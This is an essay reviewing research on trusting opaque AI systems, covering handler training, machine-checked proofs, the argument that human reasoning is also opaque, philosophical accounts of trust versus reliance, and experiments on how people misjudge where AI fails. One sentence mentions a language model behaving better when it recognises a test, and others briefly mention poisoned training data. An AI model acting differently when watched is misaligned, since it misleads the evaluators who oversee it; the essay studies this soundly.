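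Wood wants handlers to be present while developers train the system. They would learn what data it was trained on, watch it make mistakes, see how the developers corrected them, and try to trick or break it. He compares an army that buys a finished system to someone who buys a trained dog and expects it to obey a stranger. In the field, the handler would decide whether conditions were safe enough to "take off the leash" and would be accountable for the result. Afterwards, the handler would help technicians find the causes of any errors and have a say in retraining. The person in charge would then at least know when the system had changed.

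The proposal addresses when a system is likely to fail, which a failure rate leaves out. A commander who knows that a system fails once in 500 missions does not know whether it is likely to fail today, but a handler who has seen smoke confuse it may keep it back on a smoky day. However, the example of the pet owner shows that familiarity increases trust, but not that it makes the trust more accurate. Wood concedes in a footnote that familiarity does not always make owners good at predicting their pets' behaviour, and that prediction also takes some technical knowledge. He presents his approach as a sketch and reports no trials of it.

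Familiarity also gives little protection against rare failures. A handler who has watched 500 clean exercises cannot rule out a failure rate of 6 in 1,000, unless failures come with some warning. Dogs give warnings that people can learn to read, and Wood notes that their mistakes often come from fear or frenzy. An AI system is more likely to go wrong because of a programming error, bad or poisoned training data, or an enemy's electronic interference. Its handler would have to learn different cues, and there may not be any. Wood adds that military systems may be networked, so one mistake, unlike a dog's, could spread to many machines at once.

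Handlers may also become too attached to their machines. Wood cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a damaged robot. Armies use such robots partly to keep people out of danger. Wood suggests letting handlers get to know the software before it is installed in a particular vehicle or drone, so that if the machine is lost, they still have the partner they trained with.

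An army might be able to arrange all this for a few hundred handlers, and Wood mainly has such professionals in mind. It would be much harder for a hospital or bank, which usually buys a system after its maker has trained it. No group of handlers could read all the text used to train a large language model, although they could still spend time trying to make the finished model fail.

### Checking the answer instead

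All these difficulties arise because people judge an answer by the process that produced it, but sometimes they can check the answer itself. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs written in Lean. Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which a small program checks that every step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps.

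A mathematician who has a machine-checked proof does not need to know how the model found it or how often the model is right. Even a model that was wrong 99 times out of 100 would be useful, because the checker would reject its bad proofs. Distribution shift, updates and the model's behaviour under test no longer matter. Mathematicians must still trust that the checking program is sound, and a person has to confirm that the formal statement in Lean means the same as the theorem in the manuscript, but mathematicians can inspect both. OpenAI has warned that results without a machine-checked proof could contain errors.

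Nothing comparable exists for a decision about a person. No program can confirm before an operation that the AI surgeon's plan will cure this patient. The result becomes known later, but only for the surgeon the patient chose, so nobody learns what the other would have achieved. Partial checks are sometimes possible. *Building a house without foundations?* quotes a doctor with a background in anaesthesia, who said that the algorithms in anaesthesia monitors are patented and that doctors "just get a number". The same doctor said that a good doctor can look at the raw recording of the patient's brain activity and form their own opinion.

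*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* considers the decision to withdraw treatment because it can no longer help, which is especially hard to check. It suggests that a program's greater accuracy might make up for its opacity, since doctors can give reasons but may predict less well. However, disputes over these decisions often arise because families do not know what the doctors expect, or suspect that the real reason for stopping is to save resources. A program's good record does not resolve either problem. And if doctors withdraw treatment because the program predicts it will fail, the patient's death will seem to confirm the prediction even if treatment would have worked.

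## The argument that people are opaque too

A doctor who withdraws treatment can give the family reasons, but those reasons may not be what led to the decision. If people often do not know why they judge as they do, it seems unfair to reject a machine because nobody knows how it reached its answer. John Zerilli, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and Colin Gavaghan set out the main version of this argument in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). In outline:

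1. People cannot reliably report what caused their judgements.
2. Other people accept their decisions all the same.
3. Demanding more of machines is therefore a double standard.

A House of Lords committee said in 2018 that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on people's lives unless it could fully explain its decisions. Zerilli and colleagues reply that courts do not meet this standard. Appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was truthful, because the trial judge saw the witness in person. A sentencing judge may say how much weight each factor received, but nobody can see how the judge arrived at those weights.

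Zerilli and colleagues still want people to have a right to an explanation, but of the kind that people give each other. They borrow Dennett's "intentional stance", which explains behaviour by beliefs and desires instead of by the mechanism behind it. If Mary stays at home on Saturday night because she is saving for a house, nobody needs a record of her brain activity to understand why. Similarly, a car insurer could tell a driver that her night trips raised her predicted risk, and that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if they had made up 10% or less of her driving. Rudin would object that such an explanation may misdescribe the model, but the reasons a person gives may be wrong too. Dennett told Knight that machines should explain themselves better than people do, whereas Zerilli and colleagues use his theory to argue that machines need only do as well.

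### Evidence that people misreport their reasons

Much of the argument that people are opaque goes back to a 1977 article by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of their experiments, 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings, which were in fact identical. The shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position when giving their reasons, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

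People also named causes that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version that left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moved students were, yet 86% of those who read it said it had increased the emotional impact.

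Another experiment, by Nisbett and Bellows, suggests where such reasons come from. Women read a job application and rated the applicant. The researchers varied five facts about her, including whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and asked the readers how each fact had influenced them. The correlation between their answers and the real effects, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match, was 0.94 for ratings of the applicant's intelligence but −0.31 for how much they liked her. Other women, who heard only a summary of the five facts and guessed their influence, were about as accurate as the readers on both ratings. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain themselves by applying common theories about what ought to matter, which are sometimes correct, and not by observing their own thinking.

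In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. The figure was no more than 26% even when it included those who said afterwards that they had noticed something. The similarity of the two faces did not affect how often participants noticed.

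The participants' explanations for the swapped photographs were as confident, detailed and emotional as those for their real choices. Some participants cited a feature that only the rejected woman had, which could not have been the reason for their original choice. Petter Johansson, who led the research, told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that interviews afterwards ruled out the possibility that participants had noticed the swap but were too embarrassed to mention it.

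These experiments show that people can give false reasons sincerely, but not that they usually do. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had looked for situations in which people would be wrong. In 1978 the psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller reanalysed the job application experiment and found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own thinking. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics confuse the process of deciding with the causes that act on it. On that view, a shopper could know how she compared the stockings without knowing why the last pair seemed better.

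The best evidence against the sceptics is *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films, each described by nine attributes such as size or quality of plot, and then said how much each attribute had mattered to them. The researchers worked out the real weights from the choices and compared them with the reported ones. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Participants also described their own choices more accurately than observers who had seen all of those choices, which suggests they had some inside knowledge.

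The two sets of results are compatible, because Morris and colleagues asked about attributes they had listed openly, whereas Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were influenced by something they had not thought to consider. A judge may therefore know that she gave great weight to a defendant's record without knowing that his manner affected her. This weakens the claim that people are as opaque as neural networks, especially for decisions with a fixed list of factors. Zerilli and colleagues can still make the narrower claim that a sincere and sensible reason does not rule out a hidden influence.

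### Whether people only feel that they understand each other

Zerilli and colleagues suspect that people ask more of machines because they overestimate how transparent other people are. Andrea Bonezzi, Massimiliano Ostinelli and Johann Melzner tested this idea in 2022. In three of their experiments, reported in the *Supplemental Materials for The Human Black-Box*, people demanded less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithmic ones. Bonezzi and his co-authors think that people imagine how they would make a decision themselves and assume that another person does it the same way. They do this less with an algorithm, so they feel they understand it less. Young (2022) notes the paradox that judges, recruiters and doctors do not have to explain every decision either.

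*Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) found the same illusion in medicine. Psychologists usually detect it by asking people to rate how well they understand something, explain it in writing, and then rate their understanding again. If the rating falls, they understood less than they thought. In five experiments with 2,699 participants, people overestimated how well they understood the way human doctors reach decisions, which led them to believe they understood doctors better than algorithms. The illusion was part of the reason they were reluctant to use medical AI.

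Explanations may simply give people the illusion that they understand machines too. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak, in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that people felt they understood an algorithm better when they believed an explanation was available, even if they never read it. This feeling could lead them to rely on the algorithm without good reason.

All this supports the claim that people treat machines differently partly because of a mistake about themselves. But a patient who knows nothing about diagnosis, and cannot explain how a doctor recognises skin cancer, can still guess that she is more likely to get it wrong with a blurred photograph or after a night without sleep. Imagining himself in her place gives him a false sense of knowing her method, but it may also give him fairly accurate expectations of her behaviour. The experiments tested the feeling of understanding,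 so they do not show that those expectations are wrong.

### How opaque people differ from opaque machines

Hill bases a reply on this difference in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*. He accepts that an AI system can be as transparent as a person, but argues that human opacity is stable and much the same from one person to the next, because human brains evolved slowly and in similar environments. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and have different goals. Hill's extreme example is an AI system that follows its instructions in a strange way and turns the universe into paper clips, which no human official would do for any hidden reason. He also gives the more ordinary example of discrimination. Human prejudice takes fairly predictable forms, but an opaque system might discriminate in new ways that are harder to detect. He adds that if some humans were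 as varied and changeable as AI systems, people should not trust them with decisions either, so he applies the same standard to humans and AI.

However, a shared make-up does not always help people predict one another. Nisbett and Wilson describe experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, who found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when others are present. Participants insisted that the others had not influenced them. People who only heard about the experiments wrongly predicted that the presence of others would make no difference. Being human did not help them foresee the effect, because they held the same false theory as the participants. But once researchers had found the effect, they could expect it in other people and in later years, whereas a similar discovery about an AI system might apply to only one version of it.

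Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defended a double standard on other grounds in 2022. They discuss the Boeing 737 MAX that crashed on Lion Air Flight 610, killing 189 people. An automatic system relied on a single sensor for the aircraft's angle, and when that sensor failed, the system pushed the nose down. The intentional stance would describe the system as "believing" that the nose was too high, but this description hides what engineers most need to know, that the design allowed one faulty sensor to cause a disaster. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that people can inspect and change a machine's design far more easily than a human brain, so they are more responsible for what the machine does and should hold it to a higher standard.

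The argument from responsibility is sound, but the Boeing example is less helpful for neural networks. Engineers had designed the Boeing system's rules and could read them, whereas inspecting a network may reveal only its weights. Günther and Kasirzadeh reply that some networks combine pixels into features that match no human concept, so nobody can honestly describe these networks in terms of beliefs, which leaves only an explanation of their design. Such an explanation might help an auditor, but it would be of little use to a patient who wanted to know why the network had classified her scan as cancer.

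People can also answer questions and face sanctions for their mistakes. Zerilli and colleagues respond that sanctions exist because human motives can lead people astray, and that machines have no such motives to correct. This is fair for laziness or bribery, but the threat of losing a licence or reputation also makes people check their work, and sanctions give an injured person somebody to hold to account. The organisation using a machine can be held to account instead. A post on Verfassungsblog proposes keeping the existing human standard of explanation for official decisions, so that the agency remains fully responsible however it reached them and people can question it in ordinary language.

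Questioning a person can be useful even if she does not know her own motives. It may reveal that she overlooked a document or decided a similar case differently last week, and she can then change her mind. An official responsible for a program can correct the same kinds of mistake if she is free to overrule it. But she cannot reveal an influence on the program that she does not know about. Zerilli and colleagues are right to add that a reason can persuade without justifying anything. In a 1978 experiment, people were more willing to let someone jump the queue for a photocopier if they said "because I have to make copies", a reason that applied equally to everyone in the queue.

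The last difference is that organisations can copy a program, and its mistakes with it. Suppose that a patient gets three opinions, and that each doctor has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that all three are wrong is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. If all three doctors pass on the answer of the same program, which is also wrong 5% of the time, the chance is 1 in 20. Real doctors fall somewhere in between, because they learn from the same textbooks and the same misleading symptoms can fool them all. Zerilli and colleagues note that a supreme court's ruling also affects millions of people, and that high stakes call for high standards whoever decides. That answers the worry about reach, but not the loss of independent second opinions. (Copying has one advantage, since a single repair can correct the mistake everywhere.)

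### When a hunch deserves belief

If stated reasons are an uncertain guide to what moved an expert, people need another way to tell which experts to believe. Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied the successful hunches of fire commanders, agreed in a 2009 paper that an expert's intuition deserves belief if the surroundings are regular enough to offer reliable signs of what will happen next and the expert has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. A nurse who has cared for hundreds of premature babies may sense an infection before the tests show it, because the signs are real and she soon learns whether she was right. Someone who predicts political events decades ahead has neither advantage. Kahneman and Klein warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

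Neither condition requires the expert to explain anything, and both can apply to machines. A program cannot learn to predict outcomes that have no regular signs, although Kahneman and Klein noted that algorithms may do better than people where the signs are weak, because algorithms use them consistently. Feedback can mislead both people and programs. Kahneman and Klein retold the story of a doctor who felt patients' tongues to predict who would develop typhoid. He was often right because he infected patients by not washing his hands between examinations. The pneumonia program's feedback was also misleading, because treatment had lowered the asthmatics' risk.

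However, good conditions for learning are weaker evidence of what a machine has learned than of what a person has. People can assume that what someone learns from hundreds of fires has to do with heat, smoke and the way buildings collapse. Google's image program had plenty of regular examples and clear feedback, and it learned that a dumbbell includes an arm. The double-standard argument therefore works against the claim that people trust each other because they can explain themselves. But much of that trust depends on people being alike and answerable to one another, and machines may not be like people or answerable to them, even if people are opaque too.

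## The view that machines can be relied on but not trusted

Many philosophers think trust differs from reliance partly because it involves being answerable to someone. A person who relies on a clock will be disappointed if it stops, but a person who trusts a friend to keep a promise may feel betrayed and expect an apology if the friend breaks it. On this view, nobody can trust an AI system, however good its record, and Knight's question about trusting machines the way people trust each other starts from a confusion.

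### Habits, good will and commitments

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier argued that trusting someone means depending on that person's good will, and so accepting that they could do harm while not expecting them to. People can also rely on each other without trust. In her example, Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them but would not have betrayed them, because they relied on his habits and not on his good will. Similarly, after somebody has poisoned food in a shop, customers may stop trusting strangers but still rely on the strangers' fear of the security guards.

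Later philosophers doubted that good will is what distinguishes trust from reliance. Onora O'Neill observed that a patient may trust a doctor simply for her professionalism. Richard Holton pointed out that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting her. Katherine Hawley proposed in 2014 that the difference is a commitment, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* explains. If a man always brings too much lunch to work because he misjudges quantities, a colleague who eats the leftovers relies on him but does not trust him. If the two have been planning their lunches together, he may have made a commitment, and the colleague can reasonably feel betrayed when he brings nothing. A shelf that collapses under a vase has broken no commitment. Hawley thinks distrust also requires a commitment, so on her account a doctor who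 refuses to use an untested program declines to rely on it but does not distrust it.

Karen Jones argued in 1996 that people can trust only things that have wills, but she interpreted "will" broadly enough to include companies and public authorities. "Machinery can be relied on, but only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted," she wrote. Her view rules out trust in clocks and cars but allows for trust in an artificial agent. Companies now sell programs they call agents, which plan and carry out tasks for their users, but calling a program an agent does not establish that it has a will in Jones's sense.

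### Ryan's argument

In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission published guidelines for "trustworthy AI", which later helped inspire the Commission's proposal for an AI Act, according to *Keep Trusting*. The group wanted the technology itself to deserve trust, as well as the people and organisations behind it. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, replied that AI is not the kind of thing anyone can trust.

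Ryan begins with three conditions that the main accounts of trust share. The person who trusts is confident that the other party will do something, believes it is competent to do so, and is vulnerable if it does not. AI can meet all three conditions. A passenger in a self-driving car may be confident in the car, may be right that it drives well, and will be vulnerable if it doesn't. The accounts disagree about what else trust needs, so Ryan takes them one at a time.

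Affective accounts of trust, such as Baier's, require the trusted party to act out of good will and to be moved by the thought that someone is counting on it. Ryan argues that AI cannot meet these conditions because it feels nothing. Developers can program a system to imitate concern, but its decisions do not matter to it.

Normative accounts of trust concern what the trusted party ought to do. That party must understand what others expect of it, be free to refuse for a good moral reason, and be someone who can fairly be blamed for failing. In Ryan's example, a man asks a friend to keep a secret, and the secret is that he is holding a politician in his basement. The friend should break that trust and can recognise why. Ryan thinks AI cannot bear moral responsibility and so does not meet these conditions either.

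That leaves the rational account, which treats trust as a prediction from past behaviour. AI easily meets this standard, but Ryan denies that this is trust. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter about a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal penalties. The women can predict that he will treat them well, so on the rational account they can trust him. Ryan takes this to show that the account describes only reliance.

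This last step depends partly on how one uses the word "trust". The philosopher Paul Faulkner also thinks that a prediction cannot be betrayed, but he counts "predictive trust" as a real variety of trust. The employer example works because staff who know his motive can infer something his record doesn't show, that he would probably behave worse if the penalties disappeared. Most machines have no such motive to hide. The closest parallel is a language model that behaves better when it recognises a test, which raises the same practical worry whether or not the model has motives.

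The requirement of feelings is also open to question. Ryan accepts that people may be able to trust organisations, yet a company has no feelings beyond those of its staff. Either trust in a company is really trust in the people who work there, or some trust does not need a trusted party that feels anything. Ryan notes that philosophers disagree about this. His argument from responsibility is stronger, because people can fine a company, sue it or make it apologise, and none of these would mean anything to a program. (He limits his argument to AI built for specific tasks. Today's chatbots do far more, but a wider range of abilities does not by itself bring feelings or responsibility.)

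Joshua Hatherley made a similar case about medicine in 2020 and worried that patients who had to rely on AI would have less trusting relationships with their doctors. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2020), in *Trust does not need to be human*, replied that his conclusion follows only if the motives that matter between people must also matter between people and machines, which they see no need to assume.

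*Intentional machines*, another defence of trust in medical AI, separates the claim that people *cannot* trust it from the claim that they *should not*. Ryan makes both claims, which seems odd because people who cannot trust AI don't need to be warned not to. He answers that people can take a trusting attitude towards something that cannot deserve it. He calls this misplaced trust, and fears that it will mislead people about what AI can do and let companies escape blame.

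### Trust as an end to checking

Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, accepts that much trust between people works as these philosophers describe, but argues that there is another kind, which people can also have in objects. To trust something in this sense is to rely on it without thinking about whether it is reliable. A climber who trusts her rope does not keep wondering whether it will hold. Someone crossing a field full of gopher holes has to rely on the ground, but tests it at each step and so does not trust it. People trust search engines and online calendars this way too, and Nguyen thinks they often have to, since nobody has time to question everything.

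Nguyen also accepts Baier's view that betrayal is the sign of trust, but argues that people can feel betrayed by objects. They speak of the ground betraying them in an earthquake, or of their own memory betraying them. He suggests that when people stop questioning a thing, they make it part of how they think and act, so its failure feels like the failure of their own hand. He does not claim that a rope deserves moral blame when it fails.

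Ordinary speech is weak evidence for this, because people also say that a car "refuses" to start even though they don't believe it has a will. But Nguyen's distinction would be useful even if nobody ever felt betrayed by a rope. A doctor who checks each of a program's answers and a doctor who has stopped checking both rely on it, but they run very different risks. Nguyen's account describes the second doctor's attitude but does not settle whether it is justified, and if the program is faulty, her trust is also automation bias.

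Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, defines trust in a way that researchers could measure, partly by how much people check the system. He starts with what people want when they rely on AI, instead of looking for an ingredient that turns reliance into trust. People want their reliance to be appropriate, to take no more time and effort than it needs, and to be based on what the system can do. On his account, trust is a matter of degree. Other things being equal, someone trusts a system more if she monitors it less, or if she is more confident that it will succeed.

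Ferrario's example is Bob, a lung specialist who uses a program to look for COVID-19 in X-rays. Bob reads the program's documentation, compares it with the latest research, interrupts colleagues for second opinions and has an engineer build him a special interface. Suppose Bob and a colleague both choose correctly between the program's answer and their own in 95 of 100 cases, but Bob takes 20 minutes over each case and she takes two. Their reliance is equally appropriate, but she trusts the program more. Bob's checking may still be worthwhile, because what he learns could justify less checking later.

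Ferrario's definition has the advantage that an experimenter can record how long people spend checking without first deciding whether a program has good will. But under this definition, an exhausted doctor who skips the checks would also seem to trust the program more. Ferrario's requirement that reliance rest on the system's real abilities deals with this case, but it means that a high level of trust is not in itself a good sign. His definition also implies that Potter's employees trust their employer to some degree whenever they rely on him, which Baier and Ryan would reject. Ferrario expects that some scholars will always model trust in AI on trust between people, and says that nobody has yet systematically tested the quantitative version of his approach.

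The disagreement has continued since. *The epistemologies of trust* (2026), which draws on a discussion among institute leaders at George Washington University, attributes the lack of an agreed definition of "trustworthy AI" to different worldviews. Some people think of trust as something to measure, and others as a social contract or a question of power. If so, a more careful definition won't end the disagreement. *Making Trust Safe for AI?* treats the matter as conceptual engineering, the deliberate design of concepts for a purpose. It considers what the concept of trust should do, such as distinguish trust from reliance and fit the feelings people have when something fails them.

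### Trusting the institutions behind a system

Ryan advises speaking of "reliable AI" and asking whether the organisations that use it deserve trust. Most air passengers could not inspect a jet engine, for example, so they rely on the engine and trust the airline and regulators to make sure it is safe. Ryan discusses a passenger who receives poor service and resents the airline as a whole, without blaming any individual employee. He argues that people who buy through eBay similarly rely on its algorithms but trust the company to protect them from fraud.

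This arrangement also lets passengers stop checking without being reckless, provided that the inspectors who check for them do their job. Checking may damage trust, which Baier called "a fragile plant" that may not survive an inspection of its roots (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). For example, a woman who secretly follows a friend's car to make sure he drives straight home has arguably stopped trusting him.

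It is often unclear which institution would answer for an AI system's mistake. Suppose a hospital's program misses a tumour. The developer may have changed the software, the regulator may have approved it on thin evidence, the hospital may have used it on patients unlike those in the tests, and the doctor may have accepted the result too quickly. Each of them can blame the others. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that nobody controls a learning machine enough to be fairly held responsible for what it does. Ryan replies that companies have always had to answer for the products they sell, and that it would be absurd for a carmaker to disown a crash because the car had made its own decision. He thinks it is a good thing if this makes companies more cautious. This is a convincing reason to hold somebody responsible, but it does not show how to divide the blame among the four parties, and the patient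 needs them to agree on that before anyone uses the program on her.

It is also unclear whether an institution can inspect what it vouches for. A mechanic can open an engine and look for cracks. Nguyen points out that some of the artefacts people trust have outrun their makers' understanding, and gives machine learning as an example. He adds that even when the makers mean well, their intentions may be beside the point. A climber with an old rope needs to know whether this rope, after all the use it has had, will still hold. A hospital that has bought an opaque program is in a similar position, because the developer's good will does not tell it how the program performs on the hospital's own patients. The hospital can test that, but it cannot open the program and look for the crack. (Being able to look is no guarantee either, as the Boeing 737 MAX and its single sensor showed.)

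An institution can therefore deserve trust only for promises it can keep. Ryan imagines a friend who sincerely promises to climb Everest with him but is nowhere near fit enough. The friend's sincerity is not a good reason to trust him to reach the top. A bank would be making the same kind of promise if it said its opaque credit model would never treat an applicant unfairly. But it could reasonably promise to test the model for unfairness, have a person review a disputed refusal, and compensate people when it finds a mistake.

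In *Before and beyond trust*, Charalampia Kerasidou and her co-authors argue that campaigns to increase public trust in medical AI may distract from what would make that trust deserved. Because trust leaves people exposed, they want governments to first make reliance safe through enforceable laws and regulation, after which trust may develop. Baier also warned that exploitation, like justice, thrives where people trust each other.

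But if a company tests its software carefully only because it fears a fine, it resembles Potter's employer, and the public is relying on it without trusting it. For most purposes that is good enough. The company's motives matter when something happens that the rules do not cover, such as when its engineers notice a strange error that no law requires them to report. Opaque systems are likely to produce such situations, because nobody can list in advance all the ways they might fail. Enforceable rules therefore reduce, but do not remove, the public's need to trust the company.

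Braun, Bleher and Hummel (2021), in *A Leap of Faith*, doubt that any set of rules could produce that trust. Like Simmel and Möllering, they think trust involves a leap, and they conclude that it will remain fragile. They also defend distrust, which can lead people to refuse a technology, limit its power or insist on human control. Their argument is a good reason not to treat a certificate of trustworthiness as proof that people do or should trust a system. But not everyone can refuse. A patient may be able to ask for a human diagnosis, but someone the police have picked out with an algorithm cannot opt out.

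### What depends on the dispute

A program that misses one tumour in ten will miss just as many whether its users trust it or only rely on it. Testers can measure its error rate without a theory of trust, and proving that people can trust machines would not make any machine safer.

The dispute matters more for blame. Ryan fears that if people think a program can betray them, they may direct their anger at it and overlook the company that sold it. This is plausible, though he offers no evidence that people who call AI trustworthy blame its makers less. On Nguyen's account, people can trust an object without holding it morally responsible, which avoids the danger.

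The distinction between reliance and trust also affects what governments and companies can honestly tell the public. A health ministry that calls a diagnostic program "trustworthy" may mean that it has passed certain tests, in which case the ministry can publish the results. Patients may think the word means that the program has their interests at heart, which no test has shown. "Reliable" is less likely to be misunderstood in this way, but the ministry would still have to say how reliable the program is, for which patients, and who will answer to them if it is wrong.

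## Whether people's intuitions track where a machine will fail

A health ministry can publish a program's error rate, but its users still have to judge whether it is likely to be right in a particular case. People make such judgements about each other constantly, with little thought. They expect a colleague who passed an advanced mathematics exam to manage long division, and one who bungles long division to struggle with algebra. Recent experiments have tested whether people judge machines the same way, and whether doing so misleads them.

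### Too little trust or too much

Earlier researchers mostly asked whether people trust algorithms too little or too much, and found both. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to bet on it than people who had not, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported that people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. These findings are compatible because Dietvorst's participants had seen the model's mistakes, whereas Logg's generally did not find out how accurate the advice was.

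A forecasting formula does one job, so its user needs only one estimate of how good it is, but a chatbot does thousands and may be excellent at one and poor at another that looks similar. Researchers call this the "jagged frontier". *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of systems that speak dozens of languages but can fail to count the letters in a common word. People can trust such a system the right amount overall and still rely on it for the wrong tasks.

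### Expecting machines to find hard what people find hard

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people expect a machine to do worse on tasks that people find harder, a tendency they call human projection. To test for it, they needed tasks on which this expectation would be wrong. They asked adults recruited online to solve 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test, and measured each problem's difficulty for people by the share who got it wrong. They then gave each problem once to ChatGPT 3.5 (August 2023 version). It solved 82% of them, compared with 67% for the average person, but it failed about a fifth of the problems whether people found them easy or hard.

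Next, 911 participants tried some of the problems themselves and estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved each one, earning a small payment for accuracy. Another 222 did the same for a randomly chosen human. Neither group knew about the other, and the researchers never mentioned difficulty.

On average, participants expected ChatGPT to succeed 80% of the time, which was nearly right. But they overestimated it on the easiest problems, where they expected about 90% success, and underestimated it on the hardest, where they expected 65%. Their estimates fell by about 3 percentage points for every 10-point increase in how difficult the problems were for people, while the other group's estimates of human success fell by nearly 7 points.

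The tenth of participants who were most optimistic about the human test-takers produced almost the same pattern as participants did for ChatGPT. This suggests that people thought of ChatGPT much as they would think of someone who was very good at mathematics. The smaller drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that they only half believed ChatGPT was like a person.

That was a reasonable guess for people who knew little about how the program worked, but it was wrong for this program on these problems. Newer models would probably solve nearly all of them, so the experiment is poor evidence of where machines fail today. It is better evidence about people, because their estimates followed how hard the problems were for humans even though ChatGPT's results did not.

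### How one mistake changes an estimate

Human projection also affects what people learn from a mistake. Suppose that an agent is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong agent solves 95% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, and a weak agent solves 60% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. If the agent fails an easy task, the chance that it is strong is

5% ÷ (5% + 40%) = 11%,

because strong agents fail easy tasks 5% of the time and weak ones 40%. If it fails a hard task, the chance is 40% ÷ (40% + 80%), or 33%. The same method gives the results for a success:

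| What the agent does | Chance that it is strong | Chance that it solves another hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 40% |
| Solves a hard task | 75% | 50% |
| Solves an easy task | 61% | 45% |
| Fails a hard task | 33% | 33% |
| Fails an easy task | 11% | 24% |

This is good reasoning about people, and models for scoring school tests use the same logic. It fails for a machine whose mistakes are unrelated to how hard people find a task. If a strong machine solves 90% of all tasks and a weak one solves 60%, a failure on any task, easy or hard, leaves a 20% chance that the machine is the strong one. Somebody who applied the table to such a machine would judge it too harshly for failing easy tasks and too leniently for failing hard ones.

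Dreyfuss and Raux allow for people who project only partly:

perceived difficulty for the machine = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for the machine.

λ ranges from 0, for someone who ignores how hard a task is for people, to 1, for someone who considers only that. If 10% of people fail a task, the machine fails it 50% of the time, and λ is 0.75, the person will treat the task's difficulty as 20%.

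To test this, the researchers showed each participant one of ChatGPT's actual answers and asked them to revise their estimate for a different problem. After a success, estimates rose about 1.6 points more for every 10 points of added difficulty in the problem ChatGPT had solved. After a failure, they fell about 0.8 points less for every 10 points of added difficulty. Both results fit the theory, but difficulty had only half as much effect after failures.

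### Handing over too much

Misjudging where a machine will fail does harm if it leads people to give the machine the wrong work. In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux divided mathematics problems into a blue set, of which people solved 78%, and a green set, of which they solved 23%. The AI solved 66% of each. Participants chose between a human and the AI 60 times, and after each choice they saw whether the one they picked had succeeded. They then decided who would solve ten more problems of each colour.

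The best choice was to give the blue problems to humans and the green ones to the AI. This would solve 14.4 of the 20 on average, compared with 13.2 for the AI alone and 10.1 for humans alone. According to Dreyfuss and Raux, someone who fully projects will never settle on this split, because they see the AI beat humans on the green problems, infer that it has more ability, and expect it to win on the blue ones too. Someone who starts out pessimistic about the AI may never use it, and so never see evidence that would change their mind.

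Some participants saw the AI presented as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if being typed. Others saw the same AI presented as a "black box", without any human reference. In the Morgan group, 34% gave all the problems to the AI, compared with 15% in the black box group, and fewer made the best choice (55% compared with 73%). Keswani and colleagues found that people often want a system to reason as they do, but here making the AI seem human led participants to make worse choices.

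These figures come from only 59 and 58 people. In an earlier sample of 309, fewer people also gave everything to the black box, but the share making the best choice did not rise. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of those participants misjudged how hard the problems were for people, so they labelled the sets "grade school" and "high school" in the smaller sample. Presenting the AI as a black box also lowered expectations of it from the start, which partly explains why fewer people relied on it for everything. The difference remained significant after the researchers allowed for this. The evidence tentatively suggests that telling people a system is opaque can make them pay more attention to its results and assume less.

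### Mistakes no person would make

Dreyfuss and Raux then tested human projection on a real service, a chatbot called Dewey that answers parents' questions on the website of the American economist Emily Oster. Dewey chooses from answers that people have checked in advance, so when it fails, it usually gives a good answer to a different question. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to fit the seat would be as useless as advice on brands of baby food, but it would be much less strange because a person could have misread the question that way.

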